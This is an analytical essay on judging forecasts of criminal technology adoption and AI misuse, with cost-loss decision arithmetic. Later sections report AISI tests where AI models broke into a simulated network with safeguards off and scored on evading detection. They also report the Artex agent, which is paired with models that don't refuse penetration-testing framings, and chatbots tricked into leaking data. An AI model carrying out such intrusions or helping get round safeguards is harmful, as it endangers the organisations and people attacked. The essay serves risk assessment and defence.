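Criminals may be slow to adopt new technology partly because they lack money. In a summary of their research on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers write that a gang can't raise venture capital and has to pay for experiments out of its profits. They compare this to running a technology company with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A reader of the blog replied that most businesses used to start this way, and that criminals can now replace seized servers quickly and cheaply. The researchers' argument is stronger for methods that need expensive equipment, as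 early deepfakes did, than for phishing emails that anyone can write with a cheap chatbot.

### Whether the new method pays better

Security textbooks often tell students to assume that attackers will use any available method. That assumption is sensible when designing a lock, but it leads to poor forecasts. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has written several papers on why most internet users come to no harm even though many neglect basic precautions.

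*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which he wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of a thief who gets into a bank account by knowing the name of the owner's dog. This might work occasionally, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* states the condition that a criminal has to meet:

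average gain per attack > average cost per attack

The average gain includes the attacks that fail, and the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. The average gain from mass phishing easily exceeds the cost because sending two million emails costs little more than sending one million. If an attack takes work for each victim, such as researching where they went to school, the cost grows with the number of victims, so the criminal has to choose them well.

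Choosing whom to attack is hard when profitable victims are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and a gang loses money unless one attack in 20 pays off. The gang then needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as in the whole population (0.05 ÷ 0.0001). A postcode or job title is unlikely to be that informative. Without such a sign, the gang will lose money even if the attack works technically.

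Getting the money out is another obstacle. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule" who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a way that the bank can't undo. A mule is useful only once or twice before the bank notices, so Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

Herley relies mainly on argument, but he also cites some measurements. For example, one network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

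Someone checking a warning also has to compare the new method's profit with that of the gang's current method. A hypothetical gang might spend $20 on each phishing victim and steal $100, for a profit of $80. With cloned voices, it might spend $60 and steal $130, for a profit of $70. The new method would make money, but the gang would have no reason to switch. Hughes and colleagues also note that new tools can cost more than older scripts that already fit a gang's business.

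Economic reasoning can also fail to predict a crime. Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as a "possible strategy" that works best against people without good backups, and he thought bank passwords were the most valuable thing to steal from consumers. Ransomware became a much bigger business when gangs turned from consumers to companies, which could pay enough to justify hours of work on each victim.

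Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models change the economics of attacks by making it cheap to tailor one to each victim. They tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of the items it flagged were real passwords. A conventional search tool found just over 300, with less than 70% accuracy. Without human help, a model also found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

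The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, compared with $60 to $100 for the cheapest language models. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in May 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. They expected prices to keep falling, since a small model was already more accurate than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. Their experiment measured how well a model finds secrets, but not how much a criminal would earn from them. To earn anything, a blackmailer still has to frighten people into paying and collect the money.

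The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports Chainalysis's finding that cryptocurrency scams with visible links to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. The AI-linked scams also had about nine times as many transfers a day. If both kinds of scam lasted equally long, each AI-linked transfer was about half as large, so AI may have helped scammers reach more people without getting more from each payment.

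AI may also have made no difference, because large operations may simply be more likely to buy AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* quotes Chainalysis as writing only that the figures "suggest" greater efficiency. A better test would compare each operation's income before and after its first payment to a seller of AI tools.

### What the forecaster gains

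Ignacio Sbampato oversaw ESET's predictions when he was its chief business officer. In Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Predictions Are a Window into a Vendor’s Roadmap and Business Priorities*, he writes that vendors start publishing predictions in October or November because their customers are then planning the next year's budgets. The predictions often describe problems the vendor already solves, or prepare customers for its next product. In one of his examples, a company that sold automatic investigation of attacks predicted that automatic repair, its obvious next product, would become standard.

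A vendor with this motive would tend to predict crimes too early, since few customers will buy protection against something ten years away. But Sbampato's evidence is his own experience and two examples. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare how vendors and forecasters who sell nothing answer the same dated questions. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interests can also be badly wrong, as when McAfee predicted that ransomware would subside in 2017.

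Hacked companies, like vendors, benefit from exaggeration, because they probably look less careless if people think a brilliant attacker broke in. Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that almost every cybercrime gets reported as a sophisticated attack, even when it was very ordinary. Forecasters who rely on such reports will overestimate how quickly criminals adopt difficult techniques.

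A university's name on a study doesn't rule out a commercial interest. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT's business school, claimed that AI drove about 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked for a vendor, Safe Security. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that the school withdrew the paper after security experts ridiculed its methods. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes one of those experts, Kevin Beaumont, who investigates break-ins for a living, as writing that attackers still get in by old methods, such as stolen passwords and devices without the latest security updates. The case is a good reason to check who an author works for, though it doesn't prove that commercial interest produced the 80% figure.

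Trend Micro's *Be An Informed Skeptic About Security Predictions* argues that a vendor with many customers and a large research team has unique data on attacks, which can make its predictions more useful than those of a disinterested outsider. Trend Micro accepts that vendors "must show their work" and treats an unexplained prediction as marketing. The argument is reasonable, but Trend Micro is itself a vendor, and the paper doesn't compare the accuracy of vendors' and outsiders' predictions.

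Private data can also mislead the people who hold it. Kaspersky's 2018 counts did not show the ransomware gangs' move to richer victims. Trend Micro used similar data to conclude that criminals prefer mining to ransomware when Bitcoin is expensive. But in 2020, the price of Bitcoin and the total paid in ransoms both roughly quadrupled. It helps to know what data a vendor used and which crimes that data would leave out.

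### Warnings that prevent the crime

When a bank acts on a warning and the crime never happens, the defence may have worked or the forecaster may have been wrong. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why this uncertainty favours people who issue warnings. A break-in proves that a defence was too weak, but a long period without one doesn't prove that a defence was unnecessary, because an attack could still come. Herley has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't show that the password is safe.

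Herley's argument is purely logical, so it can't show how often warnings prevent crimes. A first test is to compare dates, since a defence can't explain a fall in crime that began before anyone adopted it. Much of the fall in American SIM swapping came before the new federal rules, so they can't explain that part of it.

Comparing people who acted on the warning with people who ignored it is more informative. Suppose two groups of banks each suffer 100 thefts a year, and one group adopts a new defence. The next year that group has 30 thefts and the other has 80. Thefts fell by 20 without the defence, so the defence probably accounts for about 50 of the protected group's drop of 70. The true effect would be smaller if thieves had moved from the protected banks to the others.

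Counts of attempted thefts also help. If criminals keep trying but fail more often, the defence is probably working. If they stop trying, the defence may have put them off, or they may have found an easier crime.

Even when a defence works, the warning may not have prompted it, because many companies buy protection only after losing money. The evidence of a warning's influence is better when the people who chose the defence cite the warning, as American regulators did with the Princeton experiment on SIM swapping. That is only one case, and it shows influence on the rules rather than on the number of crimes.

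Warnings could also make a crime happen sooner. Hughes and colleagues write that criminals rarely invent new kinds of attack and mostly adapt the work of universities, companies and governments. A researcher who publishes a working attack to alert defenders may therefore save criminals some of the effort of developing one.

### Wording that cannot fail

Herley also proves that if a prediction that something will happen has no deadline, it can come true but can never turn out to be false. The proof needs only logic, but the problem is common in practice. Seven of the 25 entries in the score tables for the four crimes list no timing error because the forecaster gave no date.

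Even with a deadline, a prediction is hard to check if the event is vague. Trend Micro makes fun of the prediction "A Bad Thing Will Happen Next Year", which it calls "never wrong, and never helpful". It also mentions an old industry joke about PKI, a system for issuing digital identity certificates. Every year, people predict that next year will be the year of PKI. Forecasters who never have to record a miss have little chance to learn that they are usually too early.

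Trend Micro thinks the most useful predictions look six months to two years ahead. With less notice, companies can't buy and install anything in time, and Trend Micro considers longer-range predictions too uncertain. This is one vendor's opinion, and it suits a yearly sales cycle. But Cranor's warning about SIM swapping was useful even though it came five years before the heavy American losses.

### Crimes that arrive before the warnings

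Forecasters who follow only the latest laboratory research can overlook new uses of old tools. SIM swapping required only a phone call or a visit to a shop, and the Maze gang needed only a website to threaten companies with their own stolen files. Both cases fit Hughes and colleagues' view that criminals innovate mainly in how they run their businesses and misuse ordinary services.

New crimes can also begin when victims change what they do, as SIM swapping did when banks started texting login codes. Hughes and colleagues similarly report an expectation that many of AI's first effects on crime will come from ordinary companies adopting it. People have already gotten companies' chatbots to give away data or free services. Trend Micro recommends watching how a threat develops in one region and asking whether it will spread, as American banks could have done with SIM swapping.

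Secrecy makes late warnings more likely and distorts measures of forecast accuracy. Criminals don't report their successes, so an unnoticed method may stay out of the records for years. If a gang starts using a tool in 2021 and police first document it in 2023, a forecast that named 2022 will appear to be a year too early when it was really a year too late. This effect is inferred rather than measured, because nobody can count undiscovered crimes. The argument applies especially to AI-written phishing.

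## How much weight to give a new warning about AI misuse

The 25 forecasts about the four crimes yield 15 timing errors, listed here from the most belated warning to the most premature forecast. "At least" marks errors that could still grow.

| Forecast | Crime | Prediction | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranor, 2016 | SIM swapping | Thieves take over numbers to get login codes | −9 |
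| Symantec, 2012 | Ransomware | Ransomware becomes harder to undo | 0 |
| BlackBerry survey, 2023 | AI-written phishing | Somebody credits a successful attack to ChatGPT | 0 |
| NCSC, 2024 | AI-written phishing | Criminals use more AI in deceptive messages | 0 |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | AI-written phishing | AI makes targeted phishing cheap | 0 to +1 |
| Symantec, as reported by Firstpost, 2012 | Ransomware | Ransomware leads cybercrime | +2 |
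| Trend Micro, 2017 | Ransomware | Gangs extort companies over personal data | +2 |
| McAfee, 2012 | Ransomware | Ransomware kits take the lead | +3 |
| Forrester, 2019 | Deepfakes | Heavy losses | Probably no more than +5 |
| "Yes" side of the 2018 bet | Deepfakes | A scandal in the US midterms | At least +1 |
| Forrester, 2019, using its own figure | Deepfakes | Business losses above $250 million | At least +6 |
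| Forcepoint, for 2020 | Deepfakes | Ransomware gangs blackmail victims with fakes | At least +6 |
| Kaspersky, 2018 | Ransomware | Covert mining takes its place | At least +8 |
| McAfee, 2016 | Ransomware | Ransoms move away from Bitcoin | At least +8 |
| McAfee, 2016 | Ransomware | Attacks subside | At least +9 |

The median forecast was two or three years too early, and that will hold no matter how long the six unfulfilled forecasts take to come true. The three with the largest errors are among those six, and they predicted that criminals would abandon ransomware or Bitcoin. Forecasts that criminals would adopt a method or use it more were much more accurate, and seven of them came true within about three years of the predicted date.

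Fifteen errors from 11 forecasters support only rough conclusions, and two of the errors are for the same Forrester prediction. Experts warned about three of the four crimes before criminals used them routinely (the exception was SIM swapping in the United States), but three out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The sample also contains no technology that criminals ignored, so it can't be used to estimate how often experts raise false alarms. Someone who hears that a crime will arrive next year could reasonably add two or three years as a first guess, but the four cases aren't enough to estimate the chance that it will arrive at all.

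### From a warning to a probability

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are 100 new technologies that criminals could misuse, and criminals will soon adopt 20 of them. Experts warn about 80% of those 20, which is 16, and about 50% of the other 80, which is 40. Of the 56 warnings, 16 come true, or about 29%:

P(adopted, given a warning) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 0.29

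Before the warning, the chance that criminals would soon adopt any one of these technologies was 20%. The warning raised it by only nine percentage points, even though these experts spot four out of five real threats, because they also warn about half of the technologies that come to nothing. The share of false alarms makes a big difference:

| Share of unadopted technologies that experts warn about | Chance of adoption after a warning | Chance of adoption if experts say nothing |
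|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 10% | 67% | 5% |

In the top row, experts warn equally often about technologies that criminals adopt and ones they don't, so their warnings don't help predict adoption. Experts in the bottom row rarely warn about technologies that criminals don't adopt, so a bank should take their warnings very seriously.

A second warning from an independent, middling expert would raise the 29% to about 39%. If the second expert took the warning from the first one's list, the figure should hardly change.

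### From a probability to a decision

A bank also needs to know what a precaution costs and what it would save. Call the cost C and the avoidable loss L, meaning the part of the damage that the precaution would actually prevent. Acting costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs L if the crime arrives, so its average cost is the probability p multiplied by L. The bank should act when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

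p > C / L

If the avoidable loss is $1 million, a precaution costing $250,000 has a cost-to-loss ratio of 0.25, and one costing $50,000 has a ratio of 0.05.

| Cost ratio C/L | At 20%, before the warning | At 29%, after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Act | Act |
| 0.25 | Wait | Act |
| 0.50 | Wait | Wait |

The warning changes the decision only in the middle row, because the cheap precaution was already worth buying and the expensive one still isn't. Much of the argument over whether an expert is alarmist therefore doesn't affect what a bank should do, so the bank should work out the ratio first.

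The calculation assumes that cost, loss and probability all cover the same period. If the bank pays for the defence by subscription, acting on a warning that is right about the crime but three years early can be expensive. At $100,000 a year, the bank would spend $300,000 before the defence prevented anything. It could instead wait for the first recorded cases, if it can install the defence faster than the crime spreads. Waiting would have worked for deepfake fraud, which took about four years to go from the first known case to routine use.

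### The British assessment to 2027

The NCSC, the British cybersecurity agency whose earlier phishing forecast did well, published another assessment in May 2025, covering the period to 2027. Most of the judgements in it have graded probabilities. For example, the agency judged that criminal use of AI was "highly likely" to increase, which means 80–90% on the British scale. This was a safe prediction because the increase had already begun.

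The NCSC's more useful judgement was that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial tools for penetration testing, in which companies pay hackers to probe their defences. It expected these criminals to then offer AI-enabled tools to less-skilled criminals as a service.

Something close to this happened with Artex, an AI system for penetration testing. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a developer released it in July 2026, and hackers were using it against real organisations by August. They stole personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. The NCSC was right about the kind of tool and the people it would help, though it had expected criminals to sell such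 tools to each other, and Artex was free for anyone to download.

The NCSC also judged that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" in this period, which means a probability of about 25–35%, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments. Humans Still Aim Them* (2026), the FBI reported in a December notice that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. On that evidence, the NCSC has been right about automation so far, but its judgement about skilled people is wrong if beginners can supervise the attacks. If "unlikely" is taken as 30%, the automation forecast would get a Brier score of 0.09 if it holds and 0.49 if it fails.

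The agency has since issued more urgent warnings (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). It sees a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. It also considers it "highly likely" that by 2028 somebody will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, such as power or water.

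The second forecast has a deadline and a probability, but a single attack anywhere in the country would fulfil it. If 1,000 organisations ran critical services and criminals attacked one of them in this way, the forecast would come true, although the average organisation's chance of being the victim was only 0.1%. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes a forecast that is more relevant to an ordinary company. The NCSC judges that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. A company with old, unpatched systems has good reason to replace them anyway, so its cost ratio is probably low.

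### A simulated break-in

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, published results from the hardest simulated network it has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not seen a model complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April of that year.

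AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the Zero Energy network had gone through a security design review, and that the models had to find their own way in because the designers had not planted one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

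This is excellent evidence that such an attack is feasible, with some limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team matters because models' stealth seems to have improved less than their other skills. In Irregular's independent test, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

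A company can put the result into the earlier formula, which multiplies the chances of feasibility, adoption and large harm. As an invented example, suppose it had given a 60% chance that an AI agent could break into a network like its own by the end of 2027, a 50% chance that criminals would then use one, and a 30% chance of heavy losses after that. If AISI's result raises the first number to 95%, the product rises from 9% to about 14%. The company should now act if its cost ratio is 0.10, but still wait if it is 0.25. Even a spectacular demonstration may therefore change the final probability only modestly.

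Adoption depends partly on whether criminals can get a model this capable that lacks working safeguards. The FBI found that people who attack with Artex mostly connect it to Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that don't refuse requests framed as penetration testing. Once such a model can break into a network like Zero Energy, the company should raise its second number too.

### The PHP alarm of October 2026

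In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a very large number of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that AI had helped to find, together known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that warnings "flooded headlines and social media". Many people feared that criminals would attack huge numbers of unpatched sites.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates criminals' first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October, four days before the patches, and reports mass activity soon after their release. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

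A day later, dozens of experts gave Greig a similar account. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, Greig (2026) writes that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. Google's John Hultquist thought limited exploitation might already have begun.

Hultquist's caution was sensible. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers with links to China had compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. SC Media UK's headline at that stage was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A forecast that somebody would exploit the flaws within two weeks was right, but one of mass criminal break-ins in October was wrong. Panels of security professionals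 had likewise overestimated how quickly attackers would move on the Log4Shell and BlueKeep flaws.

The alarm may have helped prevent the attacks by prompting people to install the patches. But the attempts recorded before 23 October mostly failed for technical reasons, which suggests that the flaws were hard to exploit. Comparing patched and unpatched servers would help distinguish between these explanations. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If vulnerable servers among them were not compromised in October, patching was probably not the main reason the attacks didn't happen.

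A cheap precaution can be worth taking even if the warning turns out to be false. Installing the patch might cost a bank $20,000 in overtime and prevent a $2 million loss, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. Closing the bank's website for a day to prevent the same loss might cost $500,000, so the chance would have to be above 25%. A bank that put the chance at 5% that week should have patched at once and stayed online. Japanese banks did go offline, according to Constantin. That was also reasonable if their estimate of the danger was high enough, and the lack of successful attacks doesn't prove they were wrong.

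### Biological misuse

The record of predictions about fraud is least useful for judging warnings that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. Fraud happens every day, so forecasters can check their predictions against many cases. A novice building a dangerous virus with AI's help would be very rare, and the consequences could be far worse than those of any fraud.

The best direct evidence on novices is the 2026 trial with 153 participants, which found no significant benefit from AI. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly four people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with AI making novices anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 times as likely to succeed. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and the virologists and other experts who overestimated how much those models would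 help might be closer to the truth about the models of late 2026.

The trial is a good reason to lower an estimate that depended on mid-2025 models being very helpful to beginners. Whether the lower estimate changes a decision depends again on the cost ratio. Suppose stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders cost $10 million a year and would prevent an attack that causes $100 billion in losses. The ratio is 1 in 10,000, so the checks are worth paying for if the yearly chance of the attack is higher than that. Someone who halved their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 because of the trial should still pay for them.

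The weak point of this argument is that anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss. It helps to count only the loss that the precaution would prevent, and to include its full expense and any harm it does, such as delaying legitimate research. Governments also have limited budgets, so they need to compare the precaution with other ways to prevent the same disaster.

### How experts put numbers on uplift

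Some researchers now ask experts to estimate AI's effect on cyberattacks in numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* breaks the expected yearly harm from a type of attack into four factors:

Expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per successful attack

For example, ten gangs that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, would cause an average of $10 million of harm a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the total more than doubles, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Errors multiply in the same way, so an expert who estimates each factor at twice its true value will overestimate the total by a factor of 16.

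The panel of nine security experts made two rounds of estimates for one scenario. The estimates were linked to how well AI performs on two sets of hacking tests, so that others could update them as models improve. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about the effects of AI that could solve harder tests.

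Nine experts can't cover every type of attack, so the researchers used language models to simulate experts for all nine of their scenarios. The models gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they often predicted less uplift in the quantities and gave estimates with less uncertainty. Nobody has outcomes to compare the estimates with, so we can't tell which group was right.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the expected harm. In the models, AI did not consistently help beginners more than skilled attackers, although the NCSC had expected beginners to gain more. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but a bank can still use the four factors to find out why an expert is alarmed. An expert who expects more attackers may recommend a different defence from one who expects each attack to do more damage.

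The estimates are also going out of date quickly. The experts expected much more harm once AI could reliably solve every task in the two sets of tests. On one of them, Cybench, the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025.

### Whether the old delays will hold

People who follow criminals closely often expect them to adopt AI slowly, as they did earlier technologies. A gang has to learn the tool, fit it into a business that already works and find a way to get the money out. Hughes and colleagues found little sign of a transformation on criminal forums. They also cite an earlier analysis of 160 forum threads, which found very little successful use of AI products made for criminals.

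Evidence from the Dread forum fits this view, since talk of AI was slow to reach the communities about banks and money laundering. Sundriyal and colleagues also found that most users specialise, so a gang that uses an AI agent for hacking still needs someone to launder the money. About 72% of users posted in communities covering only one stage of fraud, and fewer than 9% posted across three or more stages.

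The opposing argument is that capable agents remove the skill and labour that caused much of the delay. A criminal in 2016 who wanted to copy the Twitter phishing program needed to train a neural network. A criminal in 2026 can download Artex, connect it to a cheap model and describe the goal in ordinary language. Late 2026 provides some evidence that the delay has shrunk:

| Method | Starting point | Routine criminal use | Delay |
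|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with public-key encryption | Prototype, 1996 | 2013 | 17 years |
| Targeted phishing written by software | Prototype, 2016 | 2023 or 2024 | 7–8 years |
| The same | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2023 or 2024 | Up to about 2 years |
| Attacks run by AI | PromptLock prototype, 2025 | 2026 | About 1 year |
| The same | Artex, July 2026 | Autumn 2026 | A few months at most |

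The date for Artex is based on reports from two government agencies. The FBI reports that various attackers have run campaigns since August, some of them for money. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The different starting points explain part of the difference in the table. A free program gives criminals a working tool rather than just the idea they would get from a laboratory prototype. People have misused free programs quickly before, as when FakeApp users soon began making pornographic deepfakes. Artex is also a single case, and it attracted attention because criminals adopted it so quickly. Criminals may never have used dozens of similar tools.

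Criminals' past delays in adopting new technology are a poor reason to expect years of warning before they use the next free hacking agent. Removing the tool after its release may not help much. The developer took Artex down on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, and about 90% first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and companies testing their own systems.

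Fast adoption of AI has not yet led to a measured jump in harm. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still had not seen one at the start of November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in attacks that use AI. The number of these attacks can rise while the total stays flat if hackers are using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Incidents may also be reported late, so a rise in the total may not be visible yet.

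The NCSC told Martin's readers that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get. The attacks are also easy to detect for now because they are noisy. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. On this evidence, companies that have neglected basic security face the most urgent danger, because an AI agent can search thousands of networks for a forgotten password that no human attacker would have bothered to look for.

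Officials disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The NCSC says in its annual report that defenders have a lasting structural advantage because they own the network and can change it. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, argues that AI will help attackers more in the short term because companies can't yet trust automated defences to act alone. Both could be right, but a bank planning one year ahead should give more weight to Chismon's view.

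Past delays are also a poor guide to rare, very large harms. Fraud statistics describe many small and medium-sized losses, and a period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about how likely one is. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, ten years will pass without one about 82% of the time. Even a yearly chance of 25% would leave a 6% chance of ten years without one. Forecasters predicted deepfake losses too early, but that error may be no help in estimating the risk of an attack that shuts down a country's power supply.

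This objection is statistically correct, but it also means that waiting will almost never show such a warning to be wrong. Evidence has to come instead from laboratory trials, simulated attacks and near misses. Someone who warns of a rare disaster can also state its yearly probability, the loss a precaution would prevent and the cost of that precaution, so that others can check each number separately.
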